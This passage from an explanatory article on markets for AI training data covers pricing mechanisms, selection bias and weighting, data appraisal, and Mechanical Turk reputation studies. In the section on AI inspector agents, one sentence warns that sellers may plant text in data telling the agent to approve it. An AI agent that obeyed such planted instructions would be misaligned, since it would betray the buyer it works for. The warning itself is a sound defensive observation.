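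Other algorithms allow for overlap between contributions, such as footage that is worth less to a developer who already has similar clips. *Repeated Descent* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias, 2026) assumes that the buyer can calculate how much value each contribution would add. The buyer sets a target for the total value to buy and offers each contributor the budget divided by the target, times the value that the contribution would add. With a budget of $1,000 and a target of 100 units, a contribution that adds 2 units gets an offer of $20. The algorithm starts with the highest target, and so the lowest prices. It repeatedly halves the target, which doubles the prices, until it has bought a set amount of value. Then it returns to the lowest prices so that it doesn't overspend for long.

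If contributors arrive in random order, this method achieves on average at least 1/1046 of the value that a buyer who knew every reservation price could get. This is at least 200 times better than the guarantee in *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and colleagues, 2025). Both results show that the worst-case loss stays bounded however many contributors there are, a question that *Learning on a Budget* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Singer, 2012) had left open. But a guarantee of about 0.1% is little help in predicting how well the method would do in an ordinary purchase.

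*Bayesian Budget Feasibility with Posted Pricing* (2015) shows that a buyer who already knows how reservation prices are distributed can post prices that achieve at least 63% of the value of the best possible mechanism, provided that the buyer only has to keep to the budget on average.

### How a posted price biases the answers

To get the most contributions for a given budget, a buyer sets a price that only the cheapest contributors accept. In the example with $250, the buyer gets nothing from the 500 people who want more than 50 cents. If their opinions or kinds of data differ from those of the people who accept, the purchased data will not represent the population accurately.

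Suppose a buyer offers 1,000 people a fixed price to say which of two answers is better, and half of them prefer answer A. At that price, 80% of the people who prefer A agree to take part, but only 40% of those who prefer B do. The buyer gets 400 labels for A and 200 for B, so 67% of the labels favour A. A reward model fitted to these labels would score A about 0.7 points above B, although the 1,000 people are evenly divided. Buying more labels at the same price would not help, because they would have the same bias.

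The buyer can correct the bias by counting each label as 1 divided by the probability that its contributor accepts, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Each person who accepts then also represents similar people who refused. Each label for A counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each label for B as 1/0.4, or 2.5. The weighted totals are 500 for A and 500 for B, which restores the true 50%.

To do this, the buyer has to know the two acceptance rates, 80% and 40%, and a single posted price does not reveal them. The buyer knows only that 600 people accepted and that 400 of them prefer A. The 400 people who refused might all prefer B or all prefer A, so the true share for A could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

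Roth and Schoenebeck (2012), in *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply*, point out that any fixed payment gives a biased sample unless it is high enough for everybody to accept. Survey statisticians usually deal with refusals by making assumptions about how people's answers relate to their willingness to respond. Roth and Schoenebeck avoid these assumptions by changing how the buyer sets the price.

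### Drawing the price at random

In this method, each person states a reservation price. The buyer then draws a price at random from a distribution chosen in advance. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the buyer pays the drawn price and gets the answer. Otherwise there is no sale. As in a second-price auction, people do best by stating their true reservation price, because what they state does not affect the price drawn.

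Because the buyer chose the distribution of offers, it knows the probability of a sale at every reservation price. Suppose that the people who accepted in the earlier example want $1, and everyone else wants $3. The buyer tosses a coin for each person and offers either $1 or $3. People who want $1 always accept, and people who want $3 accept half the time. The buyer gets 400 labels for A and 200 for B from the $1 group, and about 50 for A and 150 for B from the $3 group. A's raw share is 56%. Counting each label from the $3 group twice, because only half of that group accepts, gives about 500 for each answer.

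Chen, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation*, instead use a menu of offers, so that people don't have to state a reservation price. In their example, a health agency wants to know the average weight of a population and can spend an average of $7 per person. Half the people would be weighed for nothing, a quarter want $4 and a quarter want $8. The agency offers each person a choice between being weighed for $7.20 and an 80% chance of being weighed for $8. People who want $8 choose the 80% chance, since $7.20 is too little for them. The others choose the certain payment, though those who want $4 would do equally well from either offer. The agency then multiplies each weight from people who chose the 80% chance by 1.25, to account for those in that group who weren't weighed. The menu has the same effect as offering each person $8 with a probability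 of 80% and $4 otherwise.

Abernethy, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement*, apply random prices to training a model. Contributors arrive one at a time, and the offer depends on how much their example would change the current model. For an example with effect Δ and a reservation price c, the probability that the offer is high enough is

min{1, Δ / (K√c)},

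where the buyer adjusts K so that the budget lasts. With K = 2, an example with Δ = 1 and a reservation price of $1 has a 50% chance of selling. An example with half the effect on the model has a 25% chance. When the buyer gets an example, the training algorithm divides its influence by this probability, so that expensive kinds of data keep their proper weight.

On average, the resulting model's error exceeds that of the best available model by an amount proportional to 1/√B, where B is the budget. Halving this excess therefore takes four times the money. A given budget reduces error most when the useful examples are cheap, and least when only the useful examples are expensive. The proof covers models whose training error is a convex function of their parameters, which excludes the neural networks behind chatbots. The price also depends on the example, which the buyer hasn't seen. Abernethy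 and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a hospital holding patients' records, could work out whether the sale goes ahead.

### What the correction costs

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, because a few people with large weights can move the result a long way. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the variance. Divide people into groups by reservation price, and let π be a group's share of the population, q the share of the group that prefers A, and P the probability of buying from someone in the group. If the buyer approaches n people, the variance of the estimated share for A is at most

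(1/n) × [Σ πq/P − (Σ πq)²],

and exactly this when each answer is simply A or B. A small P makes πq/P large. In the example, 60% of people want $1 and two thirds of them prefer A, while 40% want $3 and a quarter of them prefer A. With a coin toss between $1 and $3, the bracket equals 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.25, or 0.35. It would be 0.25 if everybody always accepted.

The buyer could also avoid weighting by offering $3 to fewer people, chosen at random. The table compares the two approaches at equal cost. The standard error is the typical size of the random error, in percentage points.

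| Offer | People approached | Average cost | Share for A before weighting | Standard error after any weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to everyone | 1,000 | $600 | 67% | Bias cannot be corrected |
| $1 or $3, with equal probability | 1,000 | $1,800 | 56% | 1.9 |
| $3 to everyone | 600 | $1,800 | 50% | 2.0 |
| $3 with a probability of 5%, otherwise $1 | 1,000 | $720 | 65% | 4.6 |
| $3 to everyone | 240 | $720 | 50% | 3.2 |

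The coin toss is slightly more precise than a flat $3 at the same cost. Offering $3 only 5% of the time is much less precise, because each label from the more expensive group then gets a weight of 20.

Chen and colleagues find that a buyer with a small budget should buy with a probability inversely proportional to the square root of the contributor's cost. As in the virtual surplus, this cost includes the extra money that goes to cheaper contributors. For every person who wants $3, there are 1.5 who would have accepted $1 and get an extra $2 each, so a contributor who wants $3 costs the buyer $6. The square root of 1/6 is about 0.41, so the buyer should offer $3 about 41% of the time. If there are enough people to approach, this gives 17% less variance than always offering $3 on the same budget. With larger budgets, the best rule treats all the cheaper contributors alike and applies the square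 root only to the more expensive ones.

The gain can be even smaller. In the example with the scales, the agency could spend the same average of $7 per person by offering a flat $8 to seven out of eight people, chosen at random. The menu's worst-case variance is only about 4% lower than that of this flat offer. If a buyer knows a price that nearly everyone would accept and can afford it, a flat offer to a random sample is simpler and almost as good. Random prices are more useful when reservation prices differ widely or the buyer doesn't know the highest one.

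All these calculations require the buyer to know how reservation prices are distributed. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (Chen and Zheng, 2018) drops this requirement. The buyer estimates the distribution from the reservation prices that earlier contributors reported and uses it to set the terms for the next contributor. If contributors arrive in random order, the variance of the final estimate stays within a constant factor of what a fully informed buyer would achieve.

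Chen and Zheng also let the buyer accept some bias in return for a more precise estimate. Suppose 98% of people would answer for $3 and 2% want $100. The buyer does better to leave out the 2%. This shifts the estimated share for A by at most 2 percentage points, and if the buyer approaches 1,000 people, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Offering $100 to one person in a hundred would remove the bias, but it would add about $970 to the cost and could raise the standard error to 4.7 points, because anyone in the 2% who answered would count 100 times. Most of the $100 payments would also go to people who would have accepted $3.

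### The assumption of honest data

These mechanisms give people a reason to be honest about their reservation prices, but not about the data. Roth and Schoenebeck assume that people answer truthfully or that the buyer can verify the answers. Chen and colleagues have people step on a scale for this reason. Abernethy and colleagues assume that contributors cannot fabricate data. That assumption is reasonable for medical records from a hospital, but less so for recorded phone calls, since two Neon users could have read a script to each other.

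The assumption is weakest for preference labels, because anyone can click on an answer without reading it. Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 would click at random and accept any price, while the other 800 read carefully and accept half the time. The careless people supply 200 of the 600 labels, or 33%. Weighting reduces their share to 20%, which is their share of the population, but it cannot remove them or give anyone a reason to read carefully. A buyer of preference labels would have to combine the posted price with a reward for careful answers, for example by paying more to labellers whose answers agree with other people's.

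## Assessing existing data without taking it

Buyers who use posted prices or random offers have to accept whatever quality they get. A buyer of existing data can often do better by assessing its quality. Before the sale, this requires a way to examine the data without acquiring it. After delivery, the buyer can examine everything, but the buyer and seller must have already agreed in the contract how the findings will affect the payment.

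### Free samples

In the auction that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed, the buyer estimates each seller's error variance from how much that seller's free samples vary. Before a buyer arrives, each seller chooses how many samples to show every buyer, up to a fixed maximum. Sellers therefore choose without knowing how well their data will suit a particular buyer.

Suppose good data has an error variance of 1, poor data has a variance of 100, and the buyer initially gives each seller a 60% chance of having good data. The expected variance is then 40.6. If a seller shows two samples that differ by 1, the chance of good data rises to 92% and the expected variance falls to 8.8. If the samples differ by 5, the chance falls to 3% and the expected variance rises to 97.

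Either result can hurt the seller. After the bad result, the seller beats a rival who showed nothing only if its adjusted cost is less than 42% of the rival's. After the good result, the seller wins more often but sells less, because the buyer needs fewer samples to reach the precision it wants. The buyer would order less than half as many samples as it would from a seller with the same cost who had shown nothing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under certain market conditions, these drawbacks can lead all sellers to show nothing, however many there are. This happens mainly when poor data is far worse than good data.

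If enough sellers enter and market conditions stay the same, competition leaves only one equilibrium, in which every seller shows the maximum number of samples. In the example, two samples cannot bring the expected variance below 7.2, even if they are identical, but five can bring it down to 1.01. When many sellers show five samples, at least one of them is likely to look almost perfect and also be cheap. The chance that a seller who shows fewer will win therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of rivals showing five. The profit from showing the maximum also shrinks as rivals enter, but much more slowly.

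In simulations with two to ten sellers and a maximum of five samples, full disclosure was the only equilibrium at every quality gap tested when there were ten sellers. With five sellers, showing nothing and showing two samples were both equilibria when the typical error of poor data was 140 to 250 times that of good data, a gap that separates usable data from junk. A buyer can reasonably expect samples when several sellers compete and quality differs less than this.

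### What samples can hide

The model assumes that the free samples are random draws from the data on sale. If sellers could pick their best items instead, the samples could be worthless as evidence. Suppose a seller has 1,000 items of poor data, with a variance of 100. About 40 of them will be within half a unit of the average. If the seller shows any five of those 40, a buyer who takes them for random draws will be more than 99.9% sure that the data is good.

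The buyer can keep the seller from hand-picking the sample by asering for a numbered list of items that the seller can't later change, then choosing numbers from it at random. For a video archive, the buyer would ask for short clips from many random points instead of accepting a ten-minute reel.

Even random samples can miss repetition. If an archive of 10,000 clips consists of ten copies each of 1,000 different clips, a random sample of 20 will contain no repeats about 84% of the time. The archive will therefore usually appear to have ten times as many different clips as it does. Samples also fail to reveal an error that all the items share. The buyer in the model judges the data only by how much the samples vary, so a seller who invented one number and repeated it would appear to have perfect data.

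The model also assumes that buyers use free samples only for evaluation and do not keep them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point to licences that allow only evaluation and controlled environments where a buyer can run measurements but cannot take the data away. If such an environment is secure enough, the seller can let the buyer inspect the whole dataset, which removes the opportunity to choose flattering samples.

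### Scoring data that stays secret

*Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) proposed that the buyer and seller calculate a dataset's value together before agreeing to a sale, without showing each other their files. It used secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a result from inputs that each party keeps secret.

The method splits each secret number into parts that look random. Suppose the seller's number is 7, the buyer's is 5, and both sides keep only the last two digits of any sum. The seller splits 7 into 53 and 54, which add up to 107, and the buyer splits 5 into 80 and 25. The seller sends 54 to the buyer, who sends back 80. The seller then adds 53 and 80 to get 33, and the buyer adds 54 and 25 to get 79. These results add up to 112, which gives the correct total of 12. In this example, each side could work out the other's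 number from the total, but a single score calculated from thousands of images reveals very little about any one of them.

Additions take little computation in this form, but the other operations in a neural network require many extra steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *SecDVA* that training even a four-layer network this way takes over 3.5 hours with weaker protection that assumes both sides follow the rules. Their system guards against cheating and saves time by estimating the effect of training instead of training the model.

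The estimate compares how training on the seller's data would change the model's weights with how training on the buyer's test data would change them. The score depends on how far the first change moves the weights in the direction of the second. Suppose training on the buyer's test data would raise one weight by 2 and leave another unchanged, while training on the seller's data would raise the first by 1 and the second by 3. The seller's data provides half of the useful change, and the change in the second weight adds nothing to the score.

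Before the calculation, the seller publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that hides the data but cannot match any other dataset. The system checks the data against this commitment, so the seller cannot have one dataset scored and deliver another. The buyer's model and test data also stay secret, partly because a seller who knew them could tailor the data to raise its score.

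Wang and colleagues first tested their estimate without encryption, on collections of images. They compared it with a separate measure of how much each collection helped a small image-recognition model with a new task. The correlation was above 0.8 in all 18 tests. Each of the five rival methods had a negative correlation in at least one test, so a buyer relying on it would sometimes have favoured the less useful data. The tests were small, with only five or six datasets in each correlation.

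With encryption, the system took about two hours to value one batch of data on a large transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. If a batch held 32 items, as in the unencrypted tests, valuing 10,000 items one batch at a time would take about 26 days. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and Torkamani, 2025) reports times of under 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters, excluding preparatory calculations. It saves time by scoring only a small, representative part of the dataset. Chatbots have billions of parameters, so a developer would probably have to score the data on a much smaller model and assume the results also hold for the larger one.

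Encryption reduces the need for trust but does not remove it. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, a trading platform supplies random numbers for the calculation, and the buyer and seller must each trust it not to collude with the other. The seller must also trust the buyer to use a realistic test, because a buyer who wants a lower price could enter an irrelevant one on which good data would score badly. If both sides learn the score, the seller can ask for more when it is high. The buyer can avoid this by announcing a price for each possible score in advance.

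### Sealed hardware and AI inspectors that forget

A faster method is to run the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps programs and data secret even from the machine's owner. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer and seller each send an AI agent into such an environment. The seller's agent reveals the information, the buyer's agent evaluates it, and the two negotiate a price within a budget the buyer has set. If both accept, the system releases the information and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes the session.

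In the model, the agents split the gain from trade equally. If a dataset is worth $100 to the buyer and $40 to the seller if unsold, the price is $70 and each side gains $30. Without the sealed environment, the seller would reveal nothing and no sale would happen.

The seller has to trust the companies that provide the hardware, which may be tempted to steal valuable data. Suppose a provider who steals the data has a 50% chance of being caught and would then lose $1 million. Theft is unprofitable if the data is worth less than $1 million. The seller can raise this limit by splitting the decryption key among several providers. If three of them must collude, each has a separate 50% chance of exposing the theft, and each would lose $1 million if the theft is exposed, the limit rises to $21 million. This calculation assumes that the chances of detection are independent, but if all three providers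 use chips with the same flaw, one undetected attack might work on all of them. Wang and colleagues chose encryption over sealed hardware partly because researchers keep finding new attacks on such chips.

An AI inspector can judge qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a set of office messages shows people solving real problems. It can also forget the data it has inspected, which a human inspector cannot do. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces Arrow's paradox to this human inability to forget.

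*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) simulated a market in which AI buyers inspect information before purchase and forget what they reject. The buyers had limited budgets and 110 questions to answer, using passages from 725 research papers. Sellers' agents offered the full text of passages at fixed prices. A ranking program narrowed each buyer's offers to three, and a language model read these and chose which to buy. The system then erased the rejected passages from the buyer's memory. In a comparison without inspection, buyers saw only details such as titles.

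Agents that could read information before buying it produced better answers. The language models tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) showed biases that led to irrational purchases, but they are several generations old. Prompting a model to act out a debate between someone who wanted the best information and someone who wanted to save money often improved its choices.

This is good evidence that inspection helps when the value of information is apparent from reading it. Training data is harder to judge, because an agent may find an archive clear and varied without knowing whether it would improve a particular model. The seller must also trust the marketplace to erase the agent's memory and to limit what it reports, since an agent allowed to write a long report might copy out the best material. The buyer should expect some sellers to plant text in the data that instructs the agent to approve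 it.

### Paying only if the data passes a test

Testing data after delivery can sometimes make trade possible when buyers can't judge quality beforehand. In the earlier example, good data was worth $10 and cost $6 to supply, worthless data cost $1, and a buyer facing equal numbers of each did best to buy nothing. Now suppose the buyer offers $7 for data that passes a test and nothing for data that fails, and the test passes 90% of good data and 10% of worthless data. Owners of good data accept because they expect $6.30, which is more than their $6 cost, while owners of worthless data stay away because they expect $0.70, which is less than their $1 cost. The buyer gains an average of $2.70 per good contribution, even if it discards the good data that fails.

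The test must pass good data more than six times as often as worthless data, because good data costs six times as much to supply. If it passed 20% of worthless data, the buyer would have to offer at least $6.67 to attract good data, and owners of worthless data would accept too, because they would expect to receive at least $1.33.

*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* combines such a test with an auction in which sellers state a price per sample and the error variance of their data. Each seller's score is the price multiplied by the variance, which is the price per unit of information. The seller with the lowest score wins, and the buyer pays the price per sample at which the winner's score would equal the runner-up's.

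The buyer also has to decide how many samples to buy. If n samples have a variance of V and cost p each, the buyer wants to minimize

β × V/n + p × n,

where β is the weight it gives to error. The best quantity is n = √(βV/p).

Suppose that β is 15,000, seller A has a cost of $1 per sample and a variance of 4, and seller B has a cost of $3 per sample and a variance of 2. If both are honest, A scores 4 and B scores 6, so A wins with the lower score. The buyer pays A $1.50 per sample, the price at which A's score would equal B's (1.5 × 4 = 6), and buys 200 samples. A receives $300, spends $200 and makes a profit of $100. The buyer's error term is 15,000 × 4/200, or $300.

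A cannot gain by misstating its cost, because B's score determines the payment, but it can gain by exaggerating the quality of its data. If A claims a variance of 2, the price rises to $3 per sample and the quantity falls to 100. A still receives $300 but spends only $100, so its profit doubles to $200. The buyer's error term also doubles, to $600, because the buyer gets half as many samples of the same quality.

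To discourage this, the buyer measures the variance of the delivered samples, subtracts a margin for chance, and voids the contract if the result still exceeds the variance the seller claimed. The seller then receives nothing, although it has already paid to supply the data. The table uses a margin large enough that an honest seller fails this test only about 5% of the time.

| Variance A claims (true value 4) | Samples sold | A's profit without a test | Chance of passing | A's expected profit with the test | Buyer's error term |
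|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | $100 | 95% | $85 | $300 |
| 3.5 | 175 | $125 | about 75% | about $50 | $343 |
| 2 | 100 | $200 | under 1% | about −$99 | $600 |

A stricter test would work less well. Without the margin, an honest seller would fail about half the time, because a measured variance is about as likely to be above the true value as below it. A would then expect to receive $150 for samples that cost $200, so it would not take part. A needs a two-thirds chance of passing to break even, which is the ratio of its score to B's.

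Even under the lenient test, sellers may ask for slightly more money to cover the risk of failing, or claim slightly worse data than they have. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* proves that both distortions shrink towards zero as the buyer purchases more samples. The paper also simulates a purchase of human labels for images, in which ten sellers differ in how many independent opinions they provide per image. The buyer can count the labels but cannot tell whether a seller has copied some of them. Without a test, the sellers' best strategy was to claim as many independent opinions as possible. With a lenient test, their best claim was close to the truth, and a strict test led them to understate their quality.

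The penalty is weaker for data that already exists. A seller who can deliver junk footage at almost no cost has little to lose by falsely claiming it is good. The buyer could require a deposit that the seller forfeits if the data fails, but a buyer who is allowed to keep rejected data would then have even more reason to fail good data.

### Comparing one contributor's data with another's

A variance test cannot catch a seller who invents data, because the seller can give invented numbers any variance. The buyer needs something independent to compare them with. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, study a broker who buys measurements of an unknown average and resells them. If only one contributor collects data, no payment rule can make honest collection worthwhile, because that contributor can pick any average,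 generate numbers with the right spread around it, and save the cost of measuring.

One real measurement from a second contributor is enough to change this. The broker asks the cheapest contributor to collect all but one of the measurements, and the next cheapest to collect the remaining one. It reduces each contributor's payment in proportion to the squared difference between the first contributor's average and the second's measurement. Each payment also includes a fixed amount to offset the reduction the broker expects from chance differences between honest contributors.

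The broker sets the size of the deduction so that collecting the requested amount is the contributor's best choice. Suppose the main contributor is asked to collect 100 measurements, which cost $1 each to collect. If it collects only 50 and makes up another 50 to match, it saves $50, but its average becomes less accurate, which raises the expected deduction by $100. If it collects 200, it spends another $100 but reduces the expected deduction by only $50.

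This works on average, but the payments can vary widely because one measurement is a very noisy check, and honest contributors will often disagree by a lot. In the example, the main contributor's payment has a standard deviation of about $14,000 for work that costs $100, and the contributor would sometimes owe the broker money. Few people would accept such a contract. If the second contributor also supplied 100 measurements, the standard deviation would fall to about $280. A practical scheme therefore needs much more duplicate data than the proof requires.

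Comparison also depends on the other contributor being honest. If neither collects anything and both report the same invented average, their data agrees perfectly. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that no payment rule can make collecting data the best choice whatever the others do. The broker therefore has to keep contributors from coordinating, which is difficult if they know each other or one person runs several accounts.

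The approach suits measurements of the same thing, such as the properties of a material or the prices in a shop, much better than it suits creative work. Two creators' archives should differ, and a developer may pay most for footage unlike anything it already has. A rule that penalized differences would discourage creators from offering that footage.

### Paying for a better model

A developer can pay for data according to how well a model performs after training on it, which avoids having to define quality separately for each kind of data. Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues analyse this kind of payment in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*. A buyer hires one supplier to collect data and train a classifier, but cannot see how much data the supplier collects. The buyer announces a payment for each level of accuracy, then measures the classifier's accuracy on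 hidden test data.

They find that a payment proportional to accuracy works reasonably well. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to the buyer and each training example costs the supplier $1. With n examples, the model's error rate is 0.05 + 90/n, so 1,000 examples give an error of 14%. A buyer who could watch the supplier would pay for 3,000 examples, which give 92% accuracy, and would gain $89,000 after the $3,000 cost.

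A buyer who cannot watch the supplier work might offer $250 per percentage point of accuracy. The supplier then does best by collecting 1,500 examples, which give 89% accuracy and earn it $22,250. The buyer keeps $66,750, or 75% of the ideal. This share depends on how quickly extra data reduces error, but the best proportional payment always leaves the buyer at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the ideal.

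The guarantee holds even if the buyer has only one test example. The buyer could pay $25,000 if the model gets that example right and nothing otherwise, and the supplier's expected payment would still be $22,250. But this only works if the supplier cares about the average payment and not the risk. The test example must also stay secret, since a supplier who knew it could train the model to get it right.

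A proportional payment is generous, because the supplier in the example receives $22,250 for data that cost $1,500. Most of that payment is for accuracy that is easy to reach. The buyer could instead pay $250 for each point above 80%. The supplier would still collect 1,500 examples but would receive only $2,250, and the buyer's gain would rise to $86,750.

To set such a threshold, the buyer has to know roughly how accurate a model can get. If the task were harder and even unlimited data could not raise accuracy above 80%, the supplier would refuse the contract. Buyers often don't know the best achievable accuracy, because finding it can take almost as much data as training the model. The proportional payment has the advantage that one rate works across a wide range of tasks when the supplier's costs are low enough.

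When data already exists, paying contributors according to how much their data improves a model mainly affects who accepts the offer, because contributors who know their data is good expect to earn more. A developer who already has a model can use its performance as the threshold and pay for improvement beyond it.

### When one model trains on many sources

Paying contributors by how much their data improves a model becomes much harder when a developer trains one model on data from many of them, because the contributions overlap. Suppose that either of two archives alone would raise a model's accuracy by 4 points, but together they raise it by 5. If the developer pays each contributor for the gain from their archive alone, it pays for 8 points and gets 5. If it pays each for the accuracy that would be lost without their archive, it pays for 1 point each, or only 2 of the 5.

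The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids both problems. Under this rule, the buyer pays each creator for the average improvement from their archive across every order in which the archives could be added. Here, each archive adds 4 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so the buyer pays each creator for 2.5 points, or 5 in total.

To calculate a source's Shapley value exactly, the developer has to know how the model would perform with every combination of sources. Two sources require only a few training runs, but 20 have more than a million combinations. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) notes that Shapley methods scale poorly to large datasets, and lists approximations that need less computation. But Wang and colleagues compared several methods of estimating value and found that an approximation can rank datasets wrongly.

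Random choices made during training are another obstacle because they make accuracy vary between otherwise identical runs. Suppose runs typically differ from their average accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and one creator's footage raises accuracy by 0.01 points. The developer would need about 800 pairs of runs, with and without the footage, just to reduce the typical random error to the size of the effect. Most single contributions to a large model are probably too small to measure this way.

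Contributors can also manipulate the division. If one of the two creators submits the same archive again under another name, the Shapley value counts the copy as a third source. The dishonest creator is then paid for 1.5 points per copy, or 3 in total instead of 2.5, and the honest creator's share falls from 2.5 to 2, although the model is no better. The developer therefore has to remove duplicates before dividing the money.

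A developer can do fewer runs by valuing sources in large groups, such as everything one middleman supplies. The group's effect is easier to measure, and the middleman has a reason to leave out bad footage. But the middleman still has to divide the payment among hundreds of creators, and has even less information about how much each creator's footage helped.

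## Stopping buyers from keeping data they refuse to pay for

Paying only for data that passes a test protects the buyer from paying for worthless data, but it also gives the buyer a reason to claim that good data failed, because the buyer keeps the data either way. In the earlier example, the buyer offered $7 for data that passed, and good data was worth $10 to the buyer. When good data passes, the buyer gains $3 by admitting it and $10 by claiming it failed.

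Contributors who expect this will stop selling. Owners of good data expected $6.30 from that offer and needed at least $6. If they think the buyer will lie about one in twenty of the contributions that pass, they expect slightly less than $6 and withdraw. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side bears its costs first and then depends on the other side to pay. It also hurts honest buyers, unless contributors have some reason to trust them.

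### A fixed price with a right to reject, and hourly pay

In *The Economics of Crowdsourcing*, the economist Daniel Chen compares two ways of paying for small online jobs. In the first, the buyer sets a fixed price and can reject the work. In the second, the buyer pays by the hour and uses software to confirm the hours. In both, the work is either good or worthless, and more effort makes good work more likely, with diminishing returns.

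Suppose a batch of labels is worth $12 to the buyer if it is good, and a labeller whose effort costs e dollars produces a good batch with probability e/(1 + e). Effort costing $1 gives a 50% chance of a good batch, and effort costing $2 gives 67%. The average combined gain to the buyer and labeller is highest, at $6.07, when effort costs about $2.46, which gives a 71% chance of a good batch.

At a fixed price, the labeller makes less effort than this, because they bear the full cost of being careful but receive only the price. If F(e) is the probability that effort e produces good work, the labeller chooses the effort at which F′(e) = 1/price, while the combined gain is greatest where F′(e) = 1/value. The buyer's best price is $4, at which the labeller puts in $1 of effort and half the batches are good. On average, the labeller gains $1 and the buyer gains $4. A price of $6 would raise the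 share of good batches to 59% but reduce the buyer's gain to about $3.55.

This calculation assumes that the buyer rejects only worthless batches. A buyer who also rejects half of the good ones and keeps them without paying gains $5 the first time. Once labellers expect this, the offer is worth only as much to them as an honest offer of $2. They cut their effort to about 41 cents' worth, only 29% of the batches are good, and the buyer's gain falls to $2.93. Labellers who expect payment for a quarter or less of their good batches make no effort.

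With hourly pay, the labeller in Chen's model keeps working until the bill equals the full $12 value of good work, which takes two hours at $6 an hour. Because the labeller collects the whole $12 when the batch is good, they also choose the ideal effort of $2.46. They then receive the entire gain of $6.07, and the buyer gains nothing.

A fixed price of $12 would produce the same effort and the same division of the gain as hourly pay. A buyer who limited the job to 40 minutes at $6 an hour would again pay $4, with the result described above. In the model, the buyer can also refuse to pay for worthless work under either contract. If the buyer had to pay for the hours regardless of the output, the labeller would only need to look busy. Chen describes the work as "quite preliminary", and it is more useful for showing what drives effort than for choosing between contracts.

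### How Mechanical Turk and oDesk divided the rights

Two large online markets of the time resembled Chen's two contracts. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, most tasks took seconds or minutes and paid pennies. On oDesk, which later became Upwork, employers hired programmers, designers and clerical workers for longer jobs. The table shows how each market divided the rights, according to Chen.

| | Mechanical Turk | oDesk, hourly contracts |
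|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to pay | The employer, after seeing the work | Nobody, since payment is automatic |
| Employer's protection | Can reject the work or ask for more | Can limit the hours or end the job at any time |
| Monitoring | A time limit for each task | Screenshots and work logs every ten minutes |
| Whose record others can see | The worker's | Both sides' |
| Employer's money | Paid in advance into escrow | A valid credit card |

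Employers on oDesk could also offer a fixed price and then refuse to pay it, but the unpaid job appeared on the employer's record. On Mechanical Turk, a rejection appeared only on the worker's record.

Chen suggests that Amazon could use the escrow account to make an employer pay after a valid complaint. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2018) reports that, in practice, workers had no way to appeal. Employers could refuse to pay for any reason and keep the work. Some posted the actual job as unpaid trial tasks, then rejected every answer. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which employers used to decide who could take their tasks.

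### Testing whether employer ratings are accurate

Many Mechanical Turk workers protected themselves with Turkopticon, a volunteer-run browser plug-in that let them rate employers on pay, fairness, promptness and communication. By November 2013, it held 105,909 reviews of about 23,000 employers. The ratings might have been worthless, because anyone could post a review and workers had a reason to keep the best employers to themselves.

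Benson and colleagues checked employers' ratings with a blinded audit. One research assistant, who could see the ratings, picked tasks in a random order from employers with good, bad or no ratings. A second assistant, who could not see the ratings, did the tasks and was told to work diligently on every one, so differences in how employers treated the work could not come from differences in the assistant's effort.

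| Employer's ratings | Tasks submitted | Rejected | Average days until a decision | Pay per hour after rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 223 | 3 (1.3%) | 1.7 | $2.83 |
| None | 164 | 7 (4.3%) | 2.3 | $1.96 |
| Bad | 211 | 15 (7.1%) | 3.7 | $1.99 |

Workers earned about 40% more per hour from employers with good ratings than from those with bad ratings, but non-payment accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. The rest arose because badly rated employers' tasks took longer for the same pay. Even these employers paid for 93% of the work, so a careful worker was rarely refused payment. The hourly figures don't include the harm a rejection did to the worker's approval rate.

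### Measuring what a good rating is worth to an employer

In another experiment, Benson and colleagues created 36 employer accounts on Mechanical Turk. They gave good ratings to 12 accounts and bad ratings to another 12, using 8 to 12 reviews copied from those of real employers, and left the rest unrated. Over three days, the accounts took turns offering the same job for an hour at a time. The job paid workers 20 cents to find the alcoholic drinks on a picture of a grocery receipt.

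Over the full three days, well-rated employers received work about twice as fast as badly rated ones. On the last day, a worker noticed the similar accounts and posted a list of them on Reddit. The preferred estimate leaves out the final 12 hours and adjusts for day and time of day. By this estimate, well-rated employers received work 84% faster than badly rated ones, and unrated employers received it 36% faster.

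Based on an earlier estimate of how Mechanical Turk workers respond to wages, a badly rated employer would have to offer 59 cents, and an unrated one 37 cents, to get work done as quickly as a well-rated employer offering 20 cents. Only some workers could see the ratings. In a separate survey, 55 of 100 workers mentioned Turkopticon when asked how they judged an unfamiliar employer.

The experiment found no sign that a reputation for paying also attracts people who do poor work and expect to be paid anyway. In all three groups, between 61% and 63% of the receipts were free of errors, and workers spent slightly longer on tasks for well-rated employers. But three days may be too short for careless workers to find a lenient employer, and Benson and colleagues leave the question open.

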